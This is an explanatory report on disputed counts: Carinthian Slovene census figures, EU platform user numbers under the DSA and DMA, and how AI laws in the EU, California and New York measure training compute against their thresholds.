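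When a group's size is estimated, the result depends on who chooses the method. In the Austrian census of 1991, about 14,000 Carinthians declared that they spoke Slovene, while a survey in bilingual parishes that year estimated about 50,000. The Carinthian Slovene party Enotna Lista prefers the higher figure. Neither figure is simply correct, because a person may speak Slovene in church but German in most of daily life. The research firm OGM proposed a new study of the minority in 2021, partly because the last conventional census was 20 years old. Even careful researchers would have to decide who counts as a Slovene.

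The authorities can also negotiate the result. In 2011 the Austrian government, the province of Carinthia and representatives of the Slovenes agreed on a threshold of 17.5%, which produced 164 bilingual signs, according to the House of Austrian History's *Road Sign Agreement*. The law now lists the places by name, so no sign can be removed because of a future count. Pirker (2012) observes that the political actors' interests limited the agreement to the end. The threshold was well above the 10% that the Constitutional Court had found sufficient in St. Kanzian, and a village with 15% had to accept what others had negotiated.

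Villages that are not on the list can now get bilingual names only if their municipal council votes for them. According to Austria's *Utilization of communal autonomy for implementing additional bilingual names of populated places*, a paper submitted to the United Nations, councils always had this power, but in all bilingual municipalities except one the German-speaking majority would earlier have voted against using it. Relations have since improved enough for some councils to use it. This right is still weaker for a minority than one that begins automatically at a threshold, because the majority decides whether to grant it.

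### Why most counts survive

In all these disputes, people rejected the count before they knew its result because they distrusted the officials, the question or how others would use the answers. Better arithmetic cannot remove that distrust, and neither could the 85% turnout in Carinthia, where the people whose number was in question had stayed away. A count can settle a dispute only if both sides have agreed beforehand to accept an unfavourable number, which is difficult when they disagree about whether the right should depend on a number at all.

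Most censuses that ask about ethnicity still go ahead, often with complaints about the categories or the results. Around 2000, 63% of the countries that the sociologist Ann Morning surveyed asked about ethnicity in some form. In Scotland, activists campaigned for two decades for a question about the Scots language, and in 2011 almost a third of the population said they could speak it. Statisticians and activists disagreed about what this meant, but the dispute did not endanger the census. A boycott can also fade. In Northern Ireland, the share of people with no stated religion fell from 18.5% in 1981 to about 7% in 1991.

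The risk seems to depend on what the number triggers. Cooley's comparison of Bosnia and Herzegovina with Northern Ireland supports the view that fixed ethnic quotas are especially likely to turn a census into a contest. In Bosnia, the composition of the civil service is supposed to match each group's share of the population. Northern Ireland's government has no such quotas, and parties receive ministries according to their election results. But the 1998 peace agreement allows for a referendum on a united Ireland, and both sides read the figures on religion as a forecast of the result. A number can therefore become contentious even where no rule mentions it. Two cases are too few to show how much of the conflict comes from the quotas and how much from the wars that led to them.

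## Platform user numbers under European Union law

Companies that run online platforms in the EU have to count their users and publish the result. A high enough number brings extra duties, so these companies, like French firms with close to 50 employees, have a reason to report a low figure. Users are also harder to count than employees, who have employment contracts. Many users visit without logging in, and some use only a part of the service that the law doesn't cover.

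### The 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. According to the European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), platforms and search engines had to publish their average monthly user numbers for the EU by 17 February 2023 and must update them at least every six months. Only micro and small companies are exempt. When a service reaches 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission can designate it as a *very large online platform* or *very large online search engine*.

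The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service creates, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. It also pays a fee towards the cost of supervision, which Meta and TikTok challenged in court, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of annual global sales, according to the Irish Examiner's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million*.

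The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which deals with competition, imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, large companies whose services other businesses rely on to reach customers. According to AppleInsider's *Apple told EU regulators it has three browsers, all called Safari*, two of the tests are having over 45 million monthly users in the EU and a market value of at least 75 billion euros. A company that meets the thresholds notifies the Commission but may argue that it is an exception, as an AI developer may under the AI Act.

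The DMA's annex on how to identify and count users has the same legal force as the rest of the law. For the DSA, the Commission published only non-binding questions and answers, which the European Audiovisual Observatory describes. The DSA counts *active recipients*, who include anyone who comes into contact with content on a platform, not just buyers, as Courthouse News explains.

Companies therefore counted in different ways. Allegro, a Polish marketplace, took a figure from the market research firm Gemius and added its own estimate of users in other EU countries, according to husovec.eu's *DSA MAU First Disclosure Feb2023* (2023), an archive of company statements. AliExpress reported 135.9 million users, including visitors it could not track, and warned that it might have counted some of them twice, according to husovec.eu's *DSA MAU Second Disclosure Aug2023* (2023). The possible double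 counting did not affect its duties, because AliExpress would have fallen below the threshold only if two thirds of the total were duplicates.

The choice of method matters much more for LinkedIn. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which gives the numbers that companies report, shows 45.2 million logged-in users for LinkedIn, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. Nobody can convert those visits into a number of people without knowing how often each person visited.

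### Zalando and the users it could not tell apart

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and, through its Partner Programme, goods from other sellers. The DSA treats it as an online platform only for the other sellers' goods, so only people who see those offers should count towards the 45 million threshold. In early 2023 Zalando reported about 83.3 million users for the whole site. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it also published a separate figure of about 30 million for the Partner Programme. The Commission used the higher number and designated Zalando in April 2023, and Zalando challenged the designation in court.

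In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could treat all 83 million Zalando users as having seen partners' offers, because Zalando could not tell which of them had (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site showed a single page for both, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size.

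Zalando had based its 30 million on the partners' share of the value of sales, which can be very different from the share of people who see partners' offers. Thirty million is 36% of 83.3 million. If 36% of the products on the site came from partners and visitors looked at products at random, a visitor who looked at one product would have a 36% chance of seeing a partner's offer. If every visitor looked at two products, the chance would be 1 − 0.64² = 59%, or about 49 million people. With five products each, it would be 89%, or about 74 million.

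Real visitors do not browse at random, and some may look only at brands that Zalando sells itself. But Zalando's estimate would be about right only if most visitors looked at a single product or kept to one type of seller. The court was probably right to leave Zalando above the threshold, even if 83 million is too high.

The ruling also gives companies a reason to collect better data. If the Commission had to prove which users saw what, a company could benefit from not knowing. Under the court's rule, not knowing doesn't help a company with more than 45 million relevant users, and a company with fewer gains by finding out. The rule is harsh on a company with few relevant users if separating them from the rest would cost more than carrying out the duties.

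It also depends on a reliable total. Zalando itself had published the 83.3 million figure. A company that wanted to avoid designation could learn from this to publish only the lower number, and the Commission would then have to find the total some other way.

Zalando told Euronews that it would appeal, as Kroet reported in *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules*. The company complained that the law applied unevenly without a common methodology. A German e-commerce association had supported Zalando in court, according to eucrim's *Case T-348/23*. The Commission's list, as updated on 6 November 2026, still included Zalando, with 74.5 million users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content.

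A company may have only the relevant users counted if it can separate them from the rest. WhatsApp's Channels users count towards the threshold because the feature lets people and organisations broadcast to a wide audience, but people who only use private messaging do not. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, reported 46.8 million Channels users for the second half of 2024. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) attributes the designation, which came almost a year after Meta's report, to the number of Channels users.

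### Apple's five app stores

A company can also lower its count by dividing a service into several. For example, an app store with 90 million users is above the threshold, but if the company splits it into three stores with 30 million users each, all three are below it. Even if one part remains above the threshold, the others can still be free of duties.

According to the General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), Apple told the Commission in July 2023 that it ran five app stores, for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, and that only the iPhone store met the Digital Markets Act's thresholds. Apple also said that it had three Safari browsers and five operating systems, and that only the iPhone versions were large enough.

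The Commission decided that Safari was one browser across Apple's devices, quoting Apple's advertising: "Same Safari. Different device." It also treated Apple's app stores as one service, but accepted that the operating systems were separate and designated only the iPhone's.

Apple challenged the decision on the app stores and lost in July 2026. Under the DMA's annex, two services of the same kind are distinct if their users, or the businesses that offer something on them, use them for different purposes. Apple pointed to differences in how often people used each store, what they downloaded, how many apps were available and how the store appeared on the screen. The court found that developers and customers used all five stores for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps, and that the Commission was entitled to attribute the differences to the devices.

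Apple argued that accepting five operating systems but not five app stores was inconsistent. The court replied that the DMA defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of hardware or other software, so what counts as one system depends on the device it runs on. The definition of an app store does not mention the device. Whether a company may split a service therefore depends heavily on how the law defines that type of service.

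Article 13 of the DMA is meant to stop companies from circumventing the law. The court cited it in ruling that the Commission need not accept a company's division of its services when calculating the number of users, and may consider any relevant evidence that several services are really one. Apple had openly described its division in its notification, and the same reasoning had succeeded for the operating systems, so the ruling does not mean that Apple acted in bad faith.

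Apple reported that its messaging service, iMessage, met the thresholds, but argued that the service did not belong to a category covered by the law and that, even if it did, its circumstances justified an exception. The Commission rejected the first argument but investigated the second. In February 2024 it decided not to designate Apple as a gatekeeper for iMessage, so the duties did not apply to the service.

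### Telegram's missing number

Telegram combines private messaging with public channels and groups. It reported more than 38 million monthly users in the EU in early 2023 and 41 million in the six months to February 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). In August 2024 it stopped giving a specific number and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million".

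This phrase is much harder to disprove than an exact count. If Telegram had reported 41 million users again, the Commission could have asked how the company calculated that figure and compared it with the previous one. The new wording would be true of either 20 million or 40 million users, and it doesn't show whether the number has grown. A Commission official told Bloomberg in September 2024 that the lack of an exact figure was itself a breach of the DSA.

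Other companies besides Telegram also give vague numbers. Discord, a chat service, stated in February 2026 that its user number for the second half of 2025 was "well below 45 million". The Commission's list gives only "above 45" million for Booking.com. Booking.com already has the heavier duties and could hardly avoid them by withholding the exact number, so vagueness alone is weak evidence that a company is trying to avoid the threshold. Telegram's vagueness is more suspicious because the company had previously published exact numbers that were close to the threshold and rising.

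Commission officials consulted outside data. Similarweb, which estimates internet traffic, estimated that Telegram averaged 50.7 million monthly users on Android phones in seven of the EU's 27 countries between February and July 2024. This figure excludes iPhone users and the other 20 countries, but it includes people who only send private messages, whom Similarweb cannot separate from users of channels and groups. Telegram replied that a "significant number" of its users never open the groups.

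Both claims could be true. For Telegram to be below 45 million, at least 11% of its Android users in those seven countries would have to not use its public features. The share would have to be larger among all its users across the EU. That is plausible for an app that many people use mainly for messages. Outside data can show that a platform is large without showing whether it passes the threshold.

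Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, said at the time that the Commission had its own systems and calculations for checking the accuracy of user data, as Mezha (2024) reported, citing the Financial Times. He also said that it could count all of Telegram's users if necessary. The court later approved counting all users in Zalando's case, but only because Zalando could not separate the users who should count from the rest. Telegram says it can separate its users, and in February 2025 it gave the Commission numbers for its open channels alone, which it said were below the threshold. To count everyone, the Commission would probably have to show that this breakdown was wrong or left out something that should count.

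What should count toward a platform's user number is also in dispute. In August 2026 Austria asked the EU to designate Telegram and to take closed groups into account, according to Anadolu's *Austria seeks stricter EU oversight of Telegram* (2026). A closed group of five friends resembles private messaging, while one with many thousands of members works more like a public forum. Commission Vice-President Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament that the status of Telegram's different groups depends on the DSA's general definitions. How these groups are classified could decide whether Telegram is designated, even if everyone agreed on how many people use the app.

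Two years after Telegram stopped giving a user number, the Commission was still examining whether the service had passed 45 million users, and it had not designated the company by early November 2026. In May 2026, Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* still gave the company's position as of August 2025, again without a number, although an update had been due in February. The Belgian regulator supervises Telegram in the meantime because the company's legal representative is in Belgium.

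### ChatGPT's search users

OpenAI publishes a user number for ChatGPT search, the feature that lets its chatbot look things up on the web:

| Period | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| Reported as of October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Disclosed in October 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

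The first two numbers come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI probably wasn't holding its count down to avoid designation. The March 2025 count of 41.3 million might have looked suspicious by itself because it was just below the threshold, but the next one was nearly three times as high.

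The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The duties apply from January 2027, about 15 months after OpenAI disclosed a number far above the threshold. The debate in that time was over the law's categories rather than OpenAI's count. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the DSA's definition of a search engine left it unclear whether the law covers a service that writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. A company can therefore report a truthful number and still wait a long time for the duties, because the authorities must first agree which rule the number falls under.

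The published number also counts only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the chatbot does not search the web for every conversation, so many people use ChatGPT without using search. An outsider would find it hard to tell search use from other use. This does not affect the designation while the number of search users is four times the threshold, but for a smaller chatbot it could matter as much as it did for Zalando.

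### When a low count is dishonest

The digital rights group Access Now compared the first reports, from 2023, with other figures and concluded that several companies seemed to have lowered their numbers to avoid designation. Telegram reported 38 million users, but Access Now calculated that it had at least 135 million in the EU in 2021. Discord reported "well below 45 million", but Access Now estimated about 33 million in France and Germany alone. Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, reported 37 million, but Access Now found that it had reached 45 million two years earlier.

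Many of these comparisons are between a company's total users and a number that may cover only part of the service. The DSA lets a company count only users of the part the law regulates if it can separate that part from the rest, so 38 million and 135 million could both be correct for Telegram. Access Now noted that companies can use this option to lower their numbers, and accused pornographic sites of doing so.

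Pornhub had reported 33 million users in the EU. Access Now thought this unlikely because the site had 2.5 billion visits worldwide in March 2023. That number was poor evidence, because if the average visitor came ten times a month, the site had 250 million visitors, and 33 million of them, or 13%, could quite possibly have been in the EU. But the Commission made its own determination that Pornhub had more than 45 million users in the EU, which justified Access Now's suspicion, and designated it in December 2023. The designation did not require the Commission to decide whether Pornhub had misreported or only used a favourable method.

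The Commission designated another pornographic site, Stripchat, on the same day but ended the designation in May 2025, after determining that the site had fewer than 45 million users. Its duties ended four months later. A platform's audience can change a lot within two years, so old estimates like those for Telegram and Vinted are weak evidence that a new report is false.

Companies also had some reason to complain that they had not been given a method for counting users. Access Now, which was criticising the companies, made the same complaint. It was not entirely fair, since the Commission had published questions and answers before the first deadline, but these were not binding. A company that chose the lowest defensible method may therefore have been wrong without misreporting. The excuse is weaker for Telegram's later statements, since a company does not need a common method to publish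 the number it has calculated.

Some companies report numbers just above the threshold of 45 million users. The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million and WhatsApp Channels 46.8 million. The Commission designated Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, and Reuters' *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's "very large platform" rules* reported that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had themselves declared at least 45 million users. Roblox and WhatsApp Channels would each have been below the threshold if they had left out 4% of their users. The DSA defines the count so loosely that both could probably have found a method that excluded that many.

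A company that successfully lowered its count would not be on the Commission's list, so these two examples don't show that most companies are honest. Too few platforms have about 45 million users to look for bunching, which in France involved thousands of firms. The Commission has to examine each doubtful report individually, and Telegram's case shows how long that can take when the company holds most of the data.

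## How AI laws count training compute

In the EU, the developer of a large AI model must estimate the model's training compute before the main training run begins, whereas a platform counts users it already has. The AI Act sets the threshold and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest how to calculate compute, but the developer chooses the method and supplies all the figures.

### Two thresholds and two counts

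The Act does not give a number for when a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission uses a rough test. It expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. A model can meet this test and still not be general-purpose if, for example, it was trained with 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech, because it does only one thing.

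The threshold for extra safety duties is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects this level of ability to rise as models improve, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, which lets it adjust details of the law. As training runs grow, more models will therefore pass the threshold without being among the most advanced.

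The counting rule also differs between the thresholds. For the lower one, a provider counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting the model's parameters. For the higher one, it counts cumulative computation, which generally includes everything that contributed to the model's abilities, with some exceptions, such as safety testing. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to adjust parameters and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. Its model would be below 10^25 under the narrower rule, but the cumulative count is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

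### The forecast and the notice

Because companies reserve their chips in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it, possibly months before the model is finished.

If the estimate is below the threshold, the company should keep monitoring the compute it uses during training and for as long as the model exists. For example, a company may forecast 9 × 10^24 FLOP, release the model and decide a year later to add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The two weeks begin when the company knows that the model will pass the threshold, which may be when it approves the extra training.

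The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. The Commission therefore receives this description only from companies that say they are above the threshold. It does not receive one from a company that calculated 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, where the method matters most.

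A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 under a new name may still have the later deadline. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details, so outsiders often cannot know which deadline applies.

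In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, among other changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its consolidated text, and Article 52 has no such marks, so the notification procedure seems to have stayed the same. When enforcement began in August, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the guidelines for providers among its reference documents and did not announce a new counting method.

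### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include how autonomously the model can act and what tools it can use. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

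According to the European Commission, if it designates a model whose provider did not notify it that the model had passed the threshold, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision. The provider has then been in breach for the whole time between the two.

A company that reduces its count from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 still benefits, because the burden of proof changes at the threshold. A provider above the threshold must produce evidence that its model is an exception, while the Commission must notice a model below it, examine it and justify a designation. The benefit is smaller if the model performs well enough in public to attract the Commission's attention anyway.

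### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission offers two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is the time they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second.
- U is the average share of that peak speed that the chips actually reach.

Suppose a company trains a model on 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% use, the training compute is

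4,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25

If the chips reached only 40% of their peak speed, the result would be 8.2 × 10^24. The same chips running for the same time would exceed the threshold only if they reached more than about 49% of their peak speed.

A company is unlikely to be wrong about how many chips it used or for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilization (U) is less certain because chips wait for data from one another and sit idle after a fault until the run restarts. Before training, the company can only predict U from earlier runs, and an outsider usually has to guess. In one of its examples, the Commission takes 370,000 chip-hours from a published description of a model, assumes that U is 50%, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

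When the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. If it uses several types of chip, H is their average speed, weighted by the number of each type. The Commission also wants every floating-point operation to count equally, however precise the numbers are. Many chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a provider that uses such numbers should take the higher peak speed for H to avoid counting too few operations.

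### Counting from the model

The other method estimates training compute as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

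For a model with 70 billion parameters, the amount of training text determines which side of the threshold it is on:

| Training tokens | 6 × P × D | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 23.8 trillion | 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12 | just under 10^25 |
| 24 trillion | 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 24 × 10^12 | about 1.01 × 10^25 |

A company planning to train on 24 trillion tokens could get below the threshold by leaving out less than 1% of them. This would reduce the compute actually used, not just the amount reported, and would probably make little difference to what the model can do. But it would leave almost no room for fine-tuning, which counts towards the same total.

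The formula is meant for *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead send each token through only a few of their separate parts. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, using 600 billion in the formula would make the result 15 times too high. Developers of such models normally use the smaller number for P.

The shortcut also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier tokens in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The European Commission considers this computation negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets that condition, because models have billions of parameters and far fewer tokens in each input. The condition seems to be a mistake. *Scaling laws for neural language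 models* (Kaplan and colleagues 2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, compares a twelfth of the input length with the width of the model's layers, typically in the thousands.

The difference can matter near the threshold. Suppose the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model are 8,192 numbers wide and the company trains it on passages of 8,192 tokens. The omitted work then adds about 8%. With 23 trillion tokens, the shortcut gives 9.7 × 10^24, but the fuller calculation gives about 1.05 × 10^25. A provider that followed the guidelines exactly could therefore honestly report a figure below the threshold when the fuller calculation would put it above.

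### The 30% margin

The guidelines allow for such errors. A provider may use any method as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. This last phrase means that the margin is a share of the number the provider reports, not of the true one:

| Reported estimate | Lowest true value allowed | Highest true value allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
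| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.29 × 10^25 |
| 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.82 × 10^25 |

A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have a model above the threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Conversely, a company that notifies the Commission of 1.4 × 10^25 may not have needed to.

The margin applies to the estimate and does not raise the threshold. A company that knows its model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, even though a report of 9.9 × 10^24 would be within 30% of the true figure. "Best judgement" also rules out taking the most plausible figure and subtracting 30%. But if two reasonable assumptions about U give 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25, a company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to find the first more convincing, and it could be hard to prove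 that the company did not believe it.

The European Commission says it allows the margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete. That reason weakens once training ends and the company has logs of what its chips did. The guidelines do not set a smaller margin for finished models, though they expect providers to keep monitoring how much compute they actually use. A company that keeps relying on a forecast that was too low, according to its own logs, is misreporting, because it could easily discover the error.

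### Records behind the number

Under the guidelines, a provider should document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain the result is. In the example with 4,000 chips, the provider would record where the 50% for U came from and how far off it could be. These records matter most when an estimate is just below the threshold, because the provider will not have sent the Commission a notification explaining it.

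The Act itself also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers the model's design, its training process, computational resources and energy consumption, and providers must keep it up to date.

Many providers of open-source models do not have to keep this technical documentation for the authorities. The exemption applies if anyone may use, modify and share the model freely, the provider does not charge for it, and the model is not a systemic-risk model. For such a provider, a low compute count therefore removes both the safety duties and the legal duty to keep the file that could show whether the count was right. Under the guidelines, the provider should still document its estimate, but the guidelines are not binding. However, open-source developers publish the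 number of parameters. If they also disclose the number of training tokens, anyone can use the shortcut to estimate the compute.

Energy use could be used to check reported compute, much as the payroll declaration was used to check French headcounts. A company that left out half its chip-hours would have to explain why its electricity use was so high. The check works only if the company measured its electricity use separately. If a provider doesn't know how much energy the training used, the European Commission accepts an estimate based on the computational resources, and an estimate derived from the compute count cannot reveal an error in that count.

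### When another company retrains a model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, which roughly means that the extra training used more than a third of the original compute. A company that retrains the 70-billion-parameter model from the 15-trillion-token example would become a provider if it used more than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

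To apply this test, the second company needs to know the first company's count, which may be secret. If it doesn't know the count and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model that already has systemic-risk status, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model took 10^26 FLOP, this fallback limit is a tenth of the ordinary one, so a company that knows the original count can avoid duties that would otherwise apply. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach these levels, but it expects more to do so.

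### California and New York

US lawmakers have used a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times as high as the EU's. The threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report models above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 70-billion-parameter model would need about 238 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

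California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or have started to train one and intend to use that many. As in the EU, planned computation can count. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications. The definition does not mention computation used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's lawmakers listed explicitly. The AI Act's definition mentions only floating-point numbers, but SB 53 also covers integer operations, so a developer could not lower its count under the California law by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

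SB 53 also has a revenue test. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains an equally large model has fewer duties. The EU has no such test for systemic-risk models, so a small company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to the same presumption as a large one.

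New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than 100 million dollars on computation for training. Later amendments replaced this test with a revenue threshold of 500 million dollars, like California's. Companies report both figures themselves, but revenue is easier to verify because auditors and tax authorities also examine it. Spending on computation is harder to determine, especially for a company that owns its chips and has to decide how much of their cost to assign to each model.

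Developers count their own training compute in these states too. California does not require them to notify the state when a model passes 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold must publish certain safety documents, but those documents do not have to state the model's training compute. The EU, by contrast, receives a compute figure from companies that report exceeding its threshold.

### How many models pass the thresholds

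*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two were above 10^26. These figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from outside the companies, and are now well out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

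Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, middle estimate | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The projection starts with the total computation available for AI, which is expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast given three times the weight. The projection then assumes that 40% of the computation will go into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divides this between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. It could therefore be wrong if companies change how they use their chips, even if total computation grows as expected.

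The forecast also does not show how many models the laws will cover. Some models are available only in China, and others may generate only images or video and so not count as general-purpose. The database leaves out many less prominent models, which makes the totals too low, and the forecast excludes companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning point out all these limits. The Commission also generally treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, so its count could be lower than one based on release names.

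If the forecast is roughly right, about half the models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 will also be above 10^26. Providers of those larger models could not get below the EU threshold of 10^25 by slightly understating the count. Smaller developers just above 10^25 would be most tempted to try. The largest companies would instead be tempted to understate their counts to get below the thresholds in California and New York.

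A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover fewer models than a fixed one and would better fit the Act's concern with the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a company couldn't tell whether it was covered without knowing how much computation that run had used, and the run would usually be a competitor's. One company's misreport could also move the threshold for all the others.

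### The Commission's list

Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one. Its page on the article links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its announcement of 2 August 2026 does not mention one.

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and has discussed their safety practices with them. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies that received those, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

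For online platforms, the Commission publishes the designated services and the user numbers they report, so outsiders could compare Zalando's figures or notice that Booking.com gave none. A list of AI models, even without compute figures, would let researchers look for missing ones. If they estimated a model's training compute at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and it was not on the list, its provider might have misreported, or the Commission might have accepted that it was an exception.

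## Accounting choices that lower a compute count

Two developers could arrive at very different compute counts for identical models, because each must decide which operations to count. This choice mattered less when lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so an error in the rest would usually have fitted within the 30% margin the Commission now allows. Developers now rely more on distillation, synthetic data and long training in reasoning, all of which can take a lot of computation that regulations often ignore.

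The European Commission's general rule is to count any compute that contributes to the model's abilities. That could cover almost everything an AI company does with its chips, so the guidelines also give examples of what to include and what to leave out.

### What goes in and what stays out

These examples apply to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Yes |
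| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider threw away | Yes |
| Training older models whose parameters the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores the main model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
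| Research that helped only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Some of the exclusions prevent bad incentives. If safety tests counted, a company just below the threshold would have a reason to test less. Other exclusions, such as the one for repeated calculations, can make an honest report look false. Developers often delete some of the intermediate results of training to save memory, then calculate them again later. A company that recalculates all of them performs about eight operations per parameter for each token, instead of the usual six. If its chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total, it may correctly report 9 × 10^24. An outsider who estimated the total from the number of chips might conclude that the company had misreported.

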